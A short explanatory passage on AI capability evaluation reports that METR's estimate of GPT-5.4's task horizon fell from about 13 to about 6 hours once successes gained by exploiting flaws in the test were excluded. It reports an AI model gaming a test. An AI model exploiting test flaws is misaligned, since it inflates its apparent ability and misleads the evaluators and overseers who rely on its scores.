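The score can also be too high. METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded the successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.
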